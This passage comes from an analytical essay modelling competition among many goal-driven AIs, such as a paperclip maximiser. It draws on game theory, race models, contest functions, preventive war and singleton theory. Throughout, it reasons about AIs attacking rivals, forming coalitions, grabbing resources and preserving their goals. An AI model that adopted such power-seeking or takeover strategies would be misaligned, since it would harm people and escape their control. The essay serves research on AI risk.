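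*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more modest version for states. A state's AI agents would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty, so its government could not use them to cheat. An AI could restrict the systems that work for it in the same way. Either design helps only if the other parties can check it, and a jointly built enforcer could contain a hidden flaw that favours one of its makers. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* concludes that deals to share power between major states would need much stronger enforcement than exists now.

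The enforcer also has to withstand groups of AIs acting together. Suppose three equal AIs each receive a third of the resources, and any two can easily defeat the third. Two of them could take everything and split it equally. The victim might then offer one of the attackers 60 percent to change sides, and such offers could continue without end. Tomasik points out that with more than two parties, a deal can be better for everyone than a general war and still fail because a subgroup breaks away.

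Distance makes enforcement slower. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. Delegates from its edge, travelling as radio signals, would need 110 million years to reach the centre and return, and a cheating galaxy could destroy any inspectors sent to it. He suggests mixing the factions within every galaxy so that they can watch each other locally, or settling everything before the first probes leave, either by assigning each faction its own regions or by loading every probe with the same compromise. A shared compromise prevents anyone from gaining by colonising more than their share, but the probes have to keep it intact for billions of years, which Tomasik thought would be very difficult. Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic about preserving goals, and how much of space an agreement can cover depends partly on who is right.

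If our hundred and one AIs disarm, somebody might still build another AI that isn't bound by the agreement and soon outgrows them. They can prevent this by controlling who builds AIs, or they can let newcomers join. But if every member gets an equal share, the paperclip maximiser could make a hundred copies of itself and claim a share for each. Basing shares on what the founders had at the start would be safer. Bostrom describes a rule that members of a group give preferential treatment to anyone who follows the group's code. This could bring outsiders in without conquest, because once enough agents follow the code and can detect violations, outsiders have a selfish reason to adopt it too.

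### Merging

The AIs could avoid the need for an enforcer by merging into one agent that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. The merged agent would not want to cheat either of the AIs that formed it. The rising AI from the earlier example could merge before its factory opened, when its promise couldn't otherwise be trusted. Millidge thinks the merged agent's values would have to combine those of its members, because an AI that didn't care about paperclips would refuse to join a merged agent that cared only about paperclips.

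Choosing the weights is harder than it looks. Suppose a unit of matter makes one paperclip or one staple, and the merged mind maximises $0.7P + 0.3S$, where $P$ and $S$ are the numbers of paperclips and staples. Each unit of matter is worth 0.7 as a paperclip and 0.3 as a staple, so the mind makes only paperclips. Tomasik adds the goals of two such AIs, one twice as powerful as the other, and reads the sum as an instruction to divide resources two to one. An AI that actually maximised the sum would make no staples, and a staple maximiser that foresaw this would not merge. A goal that does produce the agreed division is

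$$0.7 \ln P + 0.3 \ln S$$

where the logarithm makes each further paperclip worth less than the one before. The mind then devotes 70 percent of its matter to paperclips, but it values them differently from the original maximiser, which thought the trillionth as good as the first.

A paperclip maximiser that rewrites itself in this way has revised its goal, but without objection. It judges both mergers and treaties by how many paperclips they would produce, so if policing a treaty would take 5 percent of all resources and merging would take none, it prefers to merge. If the AIs instead keep their goals and build a separate machine to carry out the compromise, they have only made concessions. If they then hand everything to that machine and shut down, no AI has changed its goal, but no pure paperclip maximiser is left, so it has in effect agreed to be replaced.

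### Bound and unbound rivals

An agreement that binds all hundred and one AIs is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and it need not do much beyond enforcing its terms and keeping out challengers. Bostrom imagines a singleton that only guarantees security or a few other background conditions, and that its inhabitants would hardly notice from day to day. The difference between an AI among peers and a world with a singleton is therefore partly whether anything binds the rivals.

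An enforced treaty could make a large difference to the paperclip maximiser. With an equal share, it would have 1/101 of the resources and could turn almost all of that into paperclips. It would not need to arm itself or change its goal to win trust, and faster-growing rivals could not take its share while the treaty lasted. Without the treaty, the same AI, equally capable and facing the same rivals, might use up much of its share in a race or lose its goal of making paperclips altogether. But even a perfect treaty would leave the other hundred shares with its rivals, whereas an AI with no rivals would have all 101.

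## How large a lead frees an agent from its rivals?

An AI that is ahead of its rivals falls between one with equal rivals and one with none. The paperclip maximiser might be slightly more capable than each of its hundred rivals, or twenty times as capable, and it could use some of that lead to protect or pursue its goal.

### What a leader can afford

The best-known model of such a lead, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns the people who build AI, not the AIs themselves. In it, $n$ teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins.

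The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the teams don't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the top team leads the second by $\Delta$. If the top team chooses safety $s$, the second can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

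$$s(1-e) \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

So the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it chooses complete safety. Its absolute capability makes no difference, so a team at 100 with a rival at 99.9 takes the same risk as a team at 1 with a rival at 0.9.

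In this equilibrium the second team takes even fewer precautions than the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Language models did the same under some framings in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), but the pattern reversed under others.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. A large $\mu$ means that capability matters more than skimping on safety. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 2 and enmity is 1:

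| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and they seldom win. But public information can be safer than private information when both $\mu$ and enmity are low.

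A higher $\mu$ or lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but can reduce it when information is private and $\mu$ is high. With public information, extra teams matter because they shrink the typical lead. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$, which is a third of the whole range for two teams but less than a hundredth for 101.

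### From developers to AIs

*AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model fits any technology where the first team to succeed gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can go faster by relaxing its precautions. For an AI protecting its own goal, the precautions could be checks on its successors, and a disaster would be a successor with a different goal. Enmity between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would be 1, because a universe of staples would contain no more paperclips than a disaster would leave.

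The leading AI would then need a lead of at least 1 to protect its goal fully, which is as much as a rival could gain by dropping all protection of its own goal. In the earlier example with ten AIs, an AI could likewise leave its goal alone once its lead exceeded the most that revision could add. If checks barely weaken an AI, the lead it needs is tiny. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything and that rivals do not combine. The result for known capabilities also requires that the AIs can judge one another's strength.

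A leader that is far enough ahead to slow down may still choose not to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an endless race between two firms. A disaster that would harm both becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. The leader can slow down until its rival catches up, or keep racing to stay ahead, which is profitable. If the risk of disaster is low enough, the leader never slows down permanently.

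At intermediate levels of risk, what the leader does depends on how it expects its rival to respond. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races would get 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 by racing on, so it races, even though both firms would prefer to slow down together. An AI whose lead brings it resources could similarly spend a long time extending the lead before making any paperclips.

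### Ratios and gaps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling everyone's capability doubles the leader's lead and lets it choose twice as high a safety level, up to the maximum of 1. This would not happen if the race depended on the ratio of capabilities.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two formulas for the chance of winning a contest. Suppose two sides commit resources $C_1$ and $C_2$. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, the first side wins with probability

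$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}$$

where a higher $m$ makes an advantage more decisive. In Hirshleifer's difference form, the probability is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-k(C_1 - C_2)\right)}$$

where $k$ plays a similar role. If we treat capability as the resource and set $m = 1$ and $k = 0.04$, the stronger AI has these chances:

| Capabilities | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
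| 30 and 10 | 75% | 69% |
| 60 and 20 | 75% | 83% |
| 300 and 100 | 75% | 99.97% |
| 330 and 310 | 52% | 69% |

Multiplying both AIs' capabilities by ten leaves the leader's chance of winning unchanged in the ratio form, but makes the leader almost certain to win in the difference form. Adding 300 to both removes nearly all the leader's advantage in the ratio form, but leaves its chance unchanged in the difference form. "Relative capability" can therefore mean a large ratio or a large difference, and an AI can have one without the other. Two equally capable AIs each have a 50 percent chance in either form, however capable they become.

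The lead an AI needs also depends on how decisive an advantage is. In the ratio form, to have a 99 percent chance of winning, it must be 99 times as capable as its rival if $m$ is 1, but only 4.6 times as capable if $m$ is 3. As $m$ grows, the lead it needs shrinks toward zero. In the difference form with $k = 0.04$, the same chance requires a lead of 115 units, however capable the rival is.

Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio form fits battles on open ground where both sides are fully informed and their weapons stay effective. The difference form fits better when there are places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A contest between AIs across many star systems might have plenty of hiding places, so the difference form might fit it better. But $k$ might fall as weapons and defences improved together. If $k$ halved whenever capabilities doubled, the leader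 would gain nothing from the wider gap.

The two forms also differ in whether a weaker rival ever stops fighting. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything, so a rival always has a reason to resist. In the difference form, a side that commits nothing can still keep part of the prize, so a weaker rival may submit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The second side commits nothing, but the first still commits about 66 units, or about a sixth of what the prize is worth to it, and the second keeps 6.7 percent of the prize. The asymmetry here comes from how much each side values the prize, although Hirshleifer says that unequal effectiveness could also produce one.

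### Rivals that combine

An AI can be far ahead of every rival and still lose to a group of them. Suppose the paperclip AI has 200 units of capability and each of its hundred rivals has 10. If every agent fights for itself in a ratio contest with $m = 2$, the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning. If the rivals fight as one side with 1,000 units, its chance falls to 4 percent. In the difference form with $k = 0.04$, the rivals' uniting lowers the AI's chance from 95 percent to almost zero.

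With $m = 1$, however, the AI has a one in six chance whether or not the rivals combine. Combining helps them when their joint force counts for more than their separate forces added together.

Joining forces is also hard, because each member would like the others to do the fighting. In the case with $m = 2$, if one of the hundred doesn't fight, the coalition's chance of winning drops only from 96.2 to 96.1 percent. If a winning coalition shares the prize equally among all its members, including those who didn't fight, staying out reduces that member's expected share by less than a hundred-thousandth of the prize. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, finds that this problem is worse when groups fight over a fixed prize than when they also produce what they fight over. AIs dividing up a limited universe are closer to the first case.

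If AIs could make binding agreements, though, a coalition could require every member to contribute. The enforcers that would let equal AIs settle peacefully would also help weaker AIs unite against a leader. The leader could first offer some of them something to stay out of the coalition, but any such offer would be a concession, and it would have to keep out eighty of the hundred just to face a force no bigger than itself.

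### Rivals that copy

A follower can often advance faster than the leader did, because it can copy what the leader has already worked out. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the gap between a leader and a follower closes in two ways. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount $a$ each month, and copying closes a fraction $\delta$ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is $G$, the follower catches up after

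$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 4 units a month, and copying closes 12 percent of the gap. The follower then advances by 16 units in the first month, so it is about six months behind at that speed. But if the leader stops, the follower takes nearly twelve months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy.

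The leader has some freedom, because it has to advance by 16 units a month to keep its whole lead but only by 4 to avoid ever being overtaken. If it advances by 10, the gap shrinks and levels off at 50 units. If progress is proportional to the resources an AI spends on it, the leader could use three eighths of those resources to make paperclips and still keep half its lead. Whether half is enough depends on how large a gap it needs to win a fight.

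A lead can give less protection over time even if its size doesn't change. In Gan's main example, which uses illustrative numbers, two rival countries stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps growing. The follower could catch up in 12 months at the start, but in 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

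Secrecy would slow rivals' copying of the leader. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, Wu (2022) argues that an AI could keep secrets better than a company can, because its parts all share its goal and have no reason to betray it. But rivals could still make the same discoveries themselves. They also need only enough capability to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate everyone. Wu gives the example of the atomic bomb. The United States first tested one in 1945, seven years after the discovery of fission, and being the only country with the bomb still did not give it control of the world.

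### A lead that will not last

A leader that expects a rival to catch up has to decide what to do while it is still ahead. In the earlier example, an AI with three times its rival's power attacked because the rival's new factory was about to reverse the ratio. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, large and rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

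Speed matters because a slowly rising rival has time to compensate the leader. Suppose the AIs value income a tenth less for each year of delay, so this year's income makes up a tenth of the value of the whole future. Attacking now is worth 0.60 to the leader. If the factory opens next year, the most the leader can expect from waiting is all of this year's income and then a settlement of 0.30, which is worth $0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.37$, so it attacks. If the leader's chance of victory instead fell from 75 to 25 percent over ten years, it could take all of this year's income and still fight next year for 0.56. Waiting would then be worth at least $0.10 + 0.9 \times 0.56 = 0.604$, so the rival could avoid the war, but only by giving up nearly all of its income for the year.

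*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows, however, that a slow but persistent shift in power can also cause a war, sometimes only after a delay. A leader that has tolerated a rising rival for years might still attack it.

The rising AI could try to reassure the leader by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states have created demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes for this reason. The leader has to be able to verify the limits. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on how uncertainty can lead to preventive war even when the other side isn't building weapons. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration believed Iraq had a nuclear programme. A leading AI that couldn't inspect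 its rivals might make the same mistake and attack a harmless one.

If an enforcer could hold the rising AI in the factory example to its promise to leave the leader 0.70 of the future, the leader would do better to accept than to attack. It would give up nearly a third of the future while still three times as strong as its rival, because its advantage would soon be much smaller.

### Rivals who have not appeared yet

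Even an AI with no present rivals may have to take account of future ones. Economists have studied a similar problem in markets with a single seller. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, calls a market contestable if newcomers can enter without any disadvantage in technology or perceived quality, and can leave without losing what they spent on entering. If the only seller in such a market charges more than it needs to, a newcomer can undercut it, collect the profit, and leave before prices change, which is known as "hit-and-run entry". Even a monopolist therefore earns no more than a normal profit there.

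Suppose the paperclip AI is the only supplier of computing power to everyone else. Supplying it costs 100 units a year, including a normal profit, and the AI charges 150 and spends the other 50 on paperclips. In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer could charge 149 and take its customers. The AI would have to cut its price to 100 and would have nothing left for paperclips, even though it had no actual competitor. If a newcomer stood to lose 30 units by entering and leaving, the AI could keep up to 30 for paperclips.

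Baumol says that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and a powerful AI could make its own position much less contestable. It might cut its price within seconds of a newcomer's arrival, before the newcomer had sold anything. It might also destroy the newcomer, which sellers in his theory cannot do. Potential rivals therefore put much less pressure on an AI that can detect and stop them early. But the AI has to spend resources watching for them, and it can turn those resources into paperclips only if it risks missing a rival.

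### How much is enough?

A lead frees an AI from its rivals only if it is large enough for the kind of contest they are in. The lead has to hold against the strongest coalition that could form, including any newcomers, and last until the AI has achieved its goal or made its position permanent.

Suppose that at most thirty of the hundred rivals could ever work together, and that each could raise its capability from 10 to 11 units by giving up all protection of its own goal. The strongest possible coalition then has 330 units. For a 99 percent chance of beating it, the paperclip AI needs about 445 units in the difference form with $k = 0.04$, and about 1,530 in the ratio form with $m = 3$. The hundred rivals start with 1,000 units in total, so the first figure is less than half their total and the second is more than one and a half times it. If all hundred could combine, the AI would need about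 5,090 units in the ratio form.

Now suppose the ratio form applies, only thirty rivals can combine, and the AI has 3,060 units, twice what it needs. It stops growing and puts everything it can spare into paperclips, while its rivals grow by 10 percent a year. It loses its margin in just over seven years. It then has to start growing again, hold its rivals back or offer them a deal.

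## What does absolute capability change?

If a leading AI stops growing, its rivals eventually become a threat again, however capable it already is. In most of the models so far, equal AIs also gain no freedom to pursue their goals when they all become more capable. But these results depend on assuming that pursuing a goal becomes a greater burden as an AI grows, that survival depends on how capable an AI is relative to its rivals, or that a strong AI can gain by attacking a weak one. Where these assumptions fail, an AI might keep its goal just by being capable enough.

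### Goals with a fixed cost

Suppose two lineages of AIs start with 100 units of resources each and grow at 10 percent a period. One reinvests everything. The other spends 1 unit at the end of each period on looking after a single planet, so after $t$ periods it has

$$R_t = 90 \times 1.1^t + 10$$

while its rival has $100 \times 1.1^t$. As both grow, the extra 10 stops mattering, and the planet's guardian settles at 90 percent of its rival's size instead of vanishing. This is because 10 units invested at the start would yield 1 unit a period forever, so looking after the planet costs the same as giving up 10 units once. If both lineages start with 1,000 units, the guardian still gives up only 10 and settles at 99 percent.

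When the paperclip lineage spent a twentieth of its growth on its goal, starting with more resources didn't help it, and faster growth made it fall behind sooner. Faster growth does help when the goal takes a fixed amount of resources each period, as protecting the planet does. At 20 percent growth per period, the growth on 5 units is enough to protect the planet forever, and a guardian that starts with 100 units settles at 95 percent of the resources it would otherwise have had.

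The guardian also needs a minimum size. At 10 percent growth, one that starts with 10 units spends all its growth on the planet and never gets bigger. One that starts with 9 doesn't have enough left for the planet in the 25th period. Neither result depends on the rival's size.

This protection can disappear when expansion ends. Suppose the two lineages hold 200 units between them and keep growing at 10 percent, but both also lose the same fraction of their resources each period, which keeps the total at 200. The share of its resources that the guardian spends on guarding its goals no longer shrinks, and the guardian disappears after about 150 periods. If the lineages hold 2,000 units, it lasts about 1,500 periods. Being larger gives the guardian more time, but only secure property would let it continue indefinitely.

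Many goals require only a fixed amount of resources or can be completed. An AI might want to preserve one planet, prove a particular theorem or make exactly a million paperclips. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving the Earth its share.

The paperclip maximiser is different because no number of paperclips is enough, so it has a use for every resource it owns. Preventing suffering wherever the AI settles would also take more resources as its territory grew. Even looking after one planet could take more and more resources if rivals kept finding new ways to attack it.

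### Passing a test or winning a place

The geneticist Bruce Wallace distinguished hard selection from soft selection. Under hard selection, an organism survives if it meets a fixed standard, however well the others do. A severe frost might kill every seedling that can't tolerate it and spare the rest. Under soft selection, the best competitors fill a limited number of places. If a plot has room for only ten plants, the eleventh best seedling dies even if it is healthy.

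If everyone improves, everyone can survive under hard selection, but just as many still lose under soft selection. The hyper-competitive environment that Miller and colleagues describe is an extreme case of soft selection, because an AI there can die just by doing a bit worse than its peers.

AIs that can power and repair themselves seem at first to face hard selection. They need a certain amount of energy and spare parts, and these physical requirements don't rise when another AI improves. An AI that runs on a company's computers may instead face soft selection, even if it does its job well, because the company can give the computers to whichever AI does the job best.

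Crowding can turn hard selection into soft selection, though. Suppose ten AIs share 100 units of power and each needs 5 to survive. All ten can survive, whatever their rank. But if each makes a copy of itself, the twenty AIs need all the power, and any further copy has to displace an existing AI. Halving each AI's needs would make room for forty, but if the AIs doubled every year, that would delay the crowding by only a year.

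Secure property would prevent this. If each of the ten AIs owned 10 units of power, one that copied itself too often would starve only its own copies. The others would still only have to meet the fixed standard of 5 units. So whether self-sufficient AIs face hard or soft selection depends mainly on whether others can take what they need. An AI can be good enough at generating power and making repairs however capable its rivals are, but how well it must defend itself depends on who might attack.

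### When does a rival's gain matter?

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states care about absolute gains (how much they gain) or relative gains (how much more they gain than others). *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes the difference to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. In Powell's model, a state that wants only to do well for itself must still consider a rival's larger gain if the rival could use that advantage to attack it. If the rival would lose more by fighting than it could gain, the state can accept the deal that gives it the most.

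*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, explains Powell's reasoning by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they use its situation to explain how it behaves. In the same way, how much a state worries about relative gains should be explained by its security environment.

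For example, suppose two AIs each hold 100 units and can share a discovery that would give the first another 50 and the second another 20. Assume the chance of winning a war follows the ratio form with $m = 3$, and the winner takes whatever the war doesn't destroy. If a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, the first AI could expect 143 units from attacking after the deal. It would rather keep its 150, so the second AI can safely accept the deal and end up with 120.

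If a war would destroy only 10 percent, attacking would leave the first AI with 161 units on average and the second with 82. Even if they avoided the war and split what it would have destroyed equally, the second would have only about 96, so it does better to refuse the discovery and stay at 100, where neither AI gains by attacking. The second AI wants the same thing in both cases, but it has to worry about the gap only when war would destroy little.

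Multiplying all the resources by a thousand would change neither decision, but greater absolute capability could change the fraction of them that a war destroys. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that rapid AI progress might cause, the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. If AIs' weapons became more destructive in this way while their property stayed fragile, attacks would become less profitable, and each AI could worry less about the other's lead.

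Better defences can have the opposite effect. The same paper points out that a nuclear-armed state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. Its rivals might therefore feel pressure to attack before the defence was ready.

The blog post objects that the distinction is misleading, because any good worth fighting over can be divided, and a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed. India got less territory than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The objection fits well when a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser want the same matter, since any atom one keeps is lost to the other even if neither can attack. It fits much less well when an AI wants one planet and doesn't care who owns the rest.

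### If holding is cheaper than taking

An AI may not need to match its rivals if it takes far fewer resources to defend something than to seize it. Suppose an attacker has to spend 20 units to overcome each unit of defence, and an AI with 10 units puts 0.5 into defence. A rival would have to spend 10 units to take the remaining 9.5, so attacking would leave it with less than it started with, even if it had a million units. At this ratio, an AI can deter any rival that only wants its resources by putting 5 percent of them into defence.

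But the AI can't deter a rival that would accept a loss to destroy it, perhaps because the rival hates its goal or fears what it could become. Against such a rival, the AI needs defences equal to a twentieth of whatever the rival can attack with. Against a single peer with 10 units, it still needs only 0.5. If all hundred peers attacked together, it would need 50, five times everything it has. A strong advantage for defence lowers the relative capability an AI needs against such enemies, but relative capability still matters.

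Arms can also be useful to a state that never attacks. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm partly because arms influence how they settle other disputes. These states can agree to limit this competition, but the danger of war limits how far they can go. An AI whose territory was safe might therefore still lose a dispute over who could mine the asteroids outside it, so it would have a reason to build more arms than it needed for defence.

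A technology that only partly strengthened defence could leave AIs worse off if they began in a world that strongly favoured attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few arms. As offence gains an advantage, their welfare falls and then rises again, so they are worst off somewhere in between.

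### Would advanced conflict favour defence?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems appear easier to defend than to attack. Attacks across the distances between them would take a lot of resources, and there is less reason to attack because those distances slow trade and communication. The paper compares this to the suggestion that South America has had fewer wars between states because its terrain is hard to cross. A defender could also surround its system with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy any attacker that arrived near the speed of light. At 99 percent of that speed, hitting a milligram of dust would release as much energy as about 130 tonnes of TNT.

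The attacker might be able to slow down or clear a path first, but that would give the defender more time to prepare. A fast attack gives very little warning. If a projectile were launched from ten light years away at 99 percent of the speed of light, light from the launch would arrive only about 37 days before it. A fleet of small habitats might scatter in that time, but a planet could not move out of the way. An AI whose goal is to preserve one planet may therefore need few resources to pursue that goal but find it unusually hard to defend.

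Conflicts at closer range might favour attackers more. According to the paper, defending against a drone swarm now costs far more than making and running one. By its calculation, enough insect-sized drones to target every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. The authors know of no standard analysis of interstellar war, and they give only brief reasons for expecting defence to win. They acknowledge that popular portrayals suggest the opposite.

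In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that people often tell him, with a confidence that surprises him, that space warfare favours defence. If they are wrong, he thinks agents that value power and growth for their own sake could force agents with other goals into arms races, where spending a small part of their resources on defence wouldn't be enough.

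A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80 percent, and concludes that letting such power-seeking agents compete without restraint would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. This counts all of that value as lost if attackers have the advantage and none as lost otherwise. The commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary if defence were not strong enough, or while nobody was sure whether it was.

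Strong defences would protect only what an agent already holds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if settled star systems are easy to defend, the first to arrive could keep them indefinitely. In that case, an AI might need a lead over its rivals while the stars were unclaimed, but not afterwards.

Another comment on Carlsmith's talk raises a danger that would remain however great the advantage of local defence. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, others would have to police every place where somebody might try. An AI with a million times its rival's resources might still have to make concessions to that rival. Whether it had to would depend on the rival's absolute capability, because even a far weaker rival would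 be dangerous if it could trigger the decay.

### When there is nothing left to invent

If there is a limit to what anyone can discover, AIs that keep learning may end up with the same technology. Suppose the best possible technology scores 100, and each AI closes half its remaining distance to that limit every year. After five years, a leader that started at 80 and a follower that started at 60 would reach about 99.4 and 98.8. The leader's advantage would shrink from 20 points to less than one, even though both AIs had become more capable. An AI that relied on better technology to keep its goal could therefore have to compromise that goal as its own technology neared the limit.

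Before the limit, however, the same head start can become more valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example in which an economy's size is $e^{t^2}$, so its growth rate keeps increasing. Suppose one group is one unit of time ahead of another on this path. The ratio of their sizes is

$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

which is about 20 when $t = 1$ and about 150 when $t = 2$. With ordinary exponential growth, $e^t$, the leader would remain about 2.7 times as large. A period of accelerating growth could therefore create a huge lead before technology stopped improving.

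The leader might use that period to acquire something its rivals couldn't later copy. The paper's example is Russia, which increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology. Its technological lead over its neighbours has since shrunk, but the paper attributes much of its present power to the land. If two AIs have equally good technology but one owns three quarters of the resources, that one may remain three times as powerful indefinitely.

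In space, the leader might not need many resources to secure this advantage. The paper estimates that about ten billion galaxies are within reach. The minimum energy needed to send a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. If two AIs launch probes from the same place at the same top speed, the one that launches a year earlier reaches every galaxy a year earlier.

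This works only if neither AI can still improve its probes. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light could start 90 million years after one travelling at 99 percent and still reach a galaxy ten billion light years away first. A head start would be safe from later improvements only if technology were already very close to its limit.

AIs might also never reach such a limit. Carlsmith notes that writing about the distant future often assumes a point of technological maturity after which little is left to discover, and he doubts we can take this for granted. Even AIs that knew all the same things might not be equal in every conflict. Carlsmith points out that competition can have loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The winner can also depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. AIs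 with the same knowledge might build different kinds of forces and still have to respond to one another's choices.

### When an absolute level is enough

The planet's guardian shows how the relative condition can reduce to an absolute one. Suppose again that its resources grow at 10 percent, the planet costs 1 unit a period, and an attacker has to spend 20 units to overcome each unit of defence. The guardian keeps 5 percent of its resources as defences, which earn nothing. The other 95 percent have to yield at least 1 unit a period, so it needs

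$$0.10 \times 0.95 \times R \geq 1$$

or about 10.5 units in total. If it has that much, it can look after the planet indefinitely, whether its rivals have ten units or ten million. Defence costs it resources, but it has no further use for them once the planet is safe. It also has little reason to rewrite its goal to win its rivals' trust, because it needs nothing from them.

This result requires that the guardian's rivals attack only when they expect a net gain, that they value the planet no more highly than the guardian's other resources, and that nobody can threaten the planet using fewer resources, for example with vacuum decay. If a rival would accept any loss to destroy the planet, the guardian must be strong enough to stop everything that rival can send, so relative capability matters again.

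The paperclip maximiser could use the same defences to protect its goal and any territory it holds, and better defences could stop its peers from destroying or replacing it. But it wants all the matter there is, and its peers' equally good defences would stop it from taking their territories.

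## Is an agent without rivals free of all pressure?

If its hundred peers had never existed, the paperclip maximiser would have nobody to fight, trade with or reassure. The claim about relative capability implies that its goals should then stay uncompromised, but they might still be compromised by its own parts, by errors that build up over time, or by aliens it has yet to meet.

### What an AI can do without rivals

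Many strategies that would ruin an AI among peers are safe for an AI that has none. The lineage that spent an extra day checking each successor fell behind a careless one by a factor of 1,024 in 1,100 days. Without rivals, it only takes 10 percent longer to reach any given size. It can also spend a twentieth of its growth on paperclips forever, because no growth-only lineage can overtake it.

Rivals can also undermine a goal by example. A post on Econlib (2005) argues that succession is the key to a totalitarian state's survival. While freer states exist, a totalitarian one has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. The post therefore concludes that any movement towards world government is a great danger. Bostrom lists other outside checks on a badly run state: neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better ideas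 may leak in. A bad singleton would face none of these, so having no rivals protects bad goals as well as good ones.

### Changing what thrives

A singleton can also decide which of its parts do well, because it sets the laws and taxes that partly determine their growth rates. Suppose the growth-only lineage and the paperclip lineage, with growth rates of 10 and 9.5 percent, are both part of a singleton that favours paperclips. If it taxes the growth-only lineage enough to reduce its growth to 9 percent, the paperclip lineage will be ahead by 148 to 1 after 1,000 periods, instead of behind by the same ratio.

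Bostrom proposes a singleton as a remedy for the future in which efficient but joyless or unconscious agents displace those whose lives are worth living. The singleton could ban minds from outsourcing their functions, but he prefers that it tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth keeping. Agents would still outsource the tasks where it helped most. The singleton could leave most other agents alone, since many would be harmless or useful, and restrain only those that threatened to shrink the total territory of the agents it favoured.

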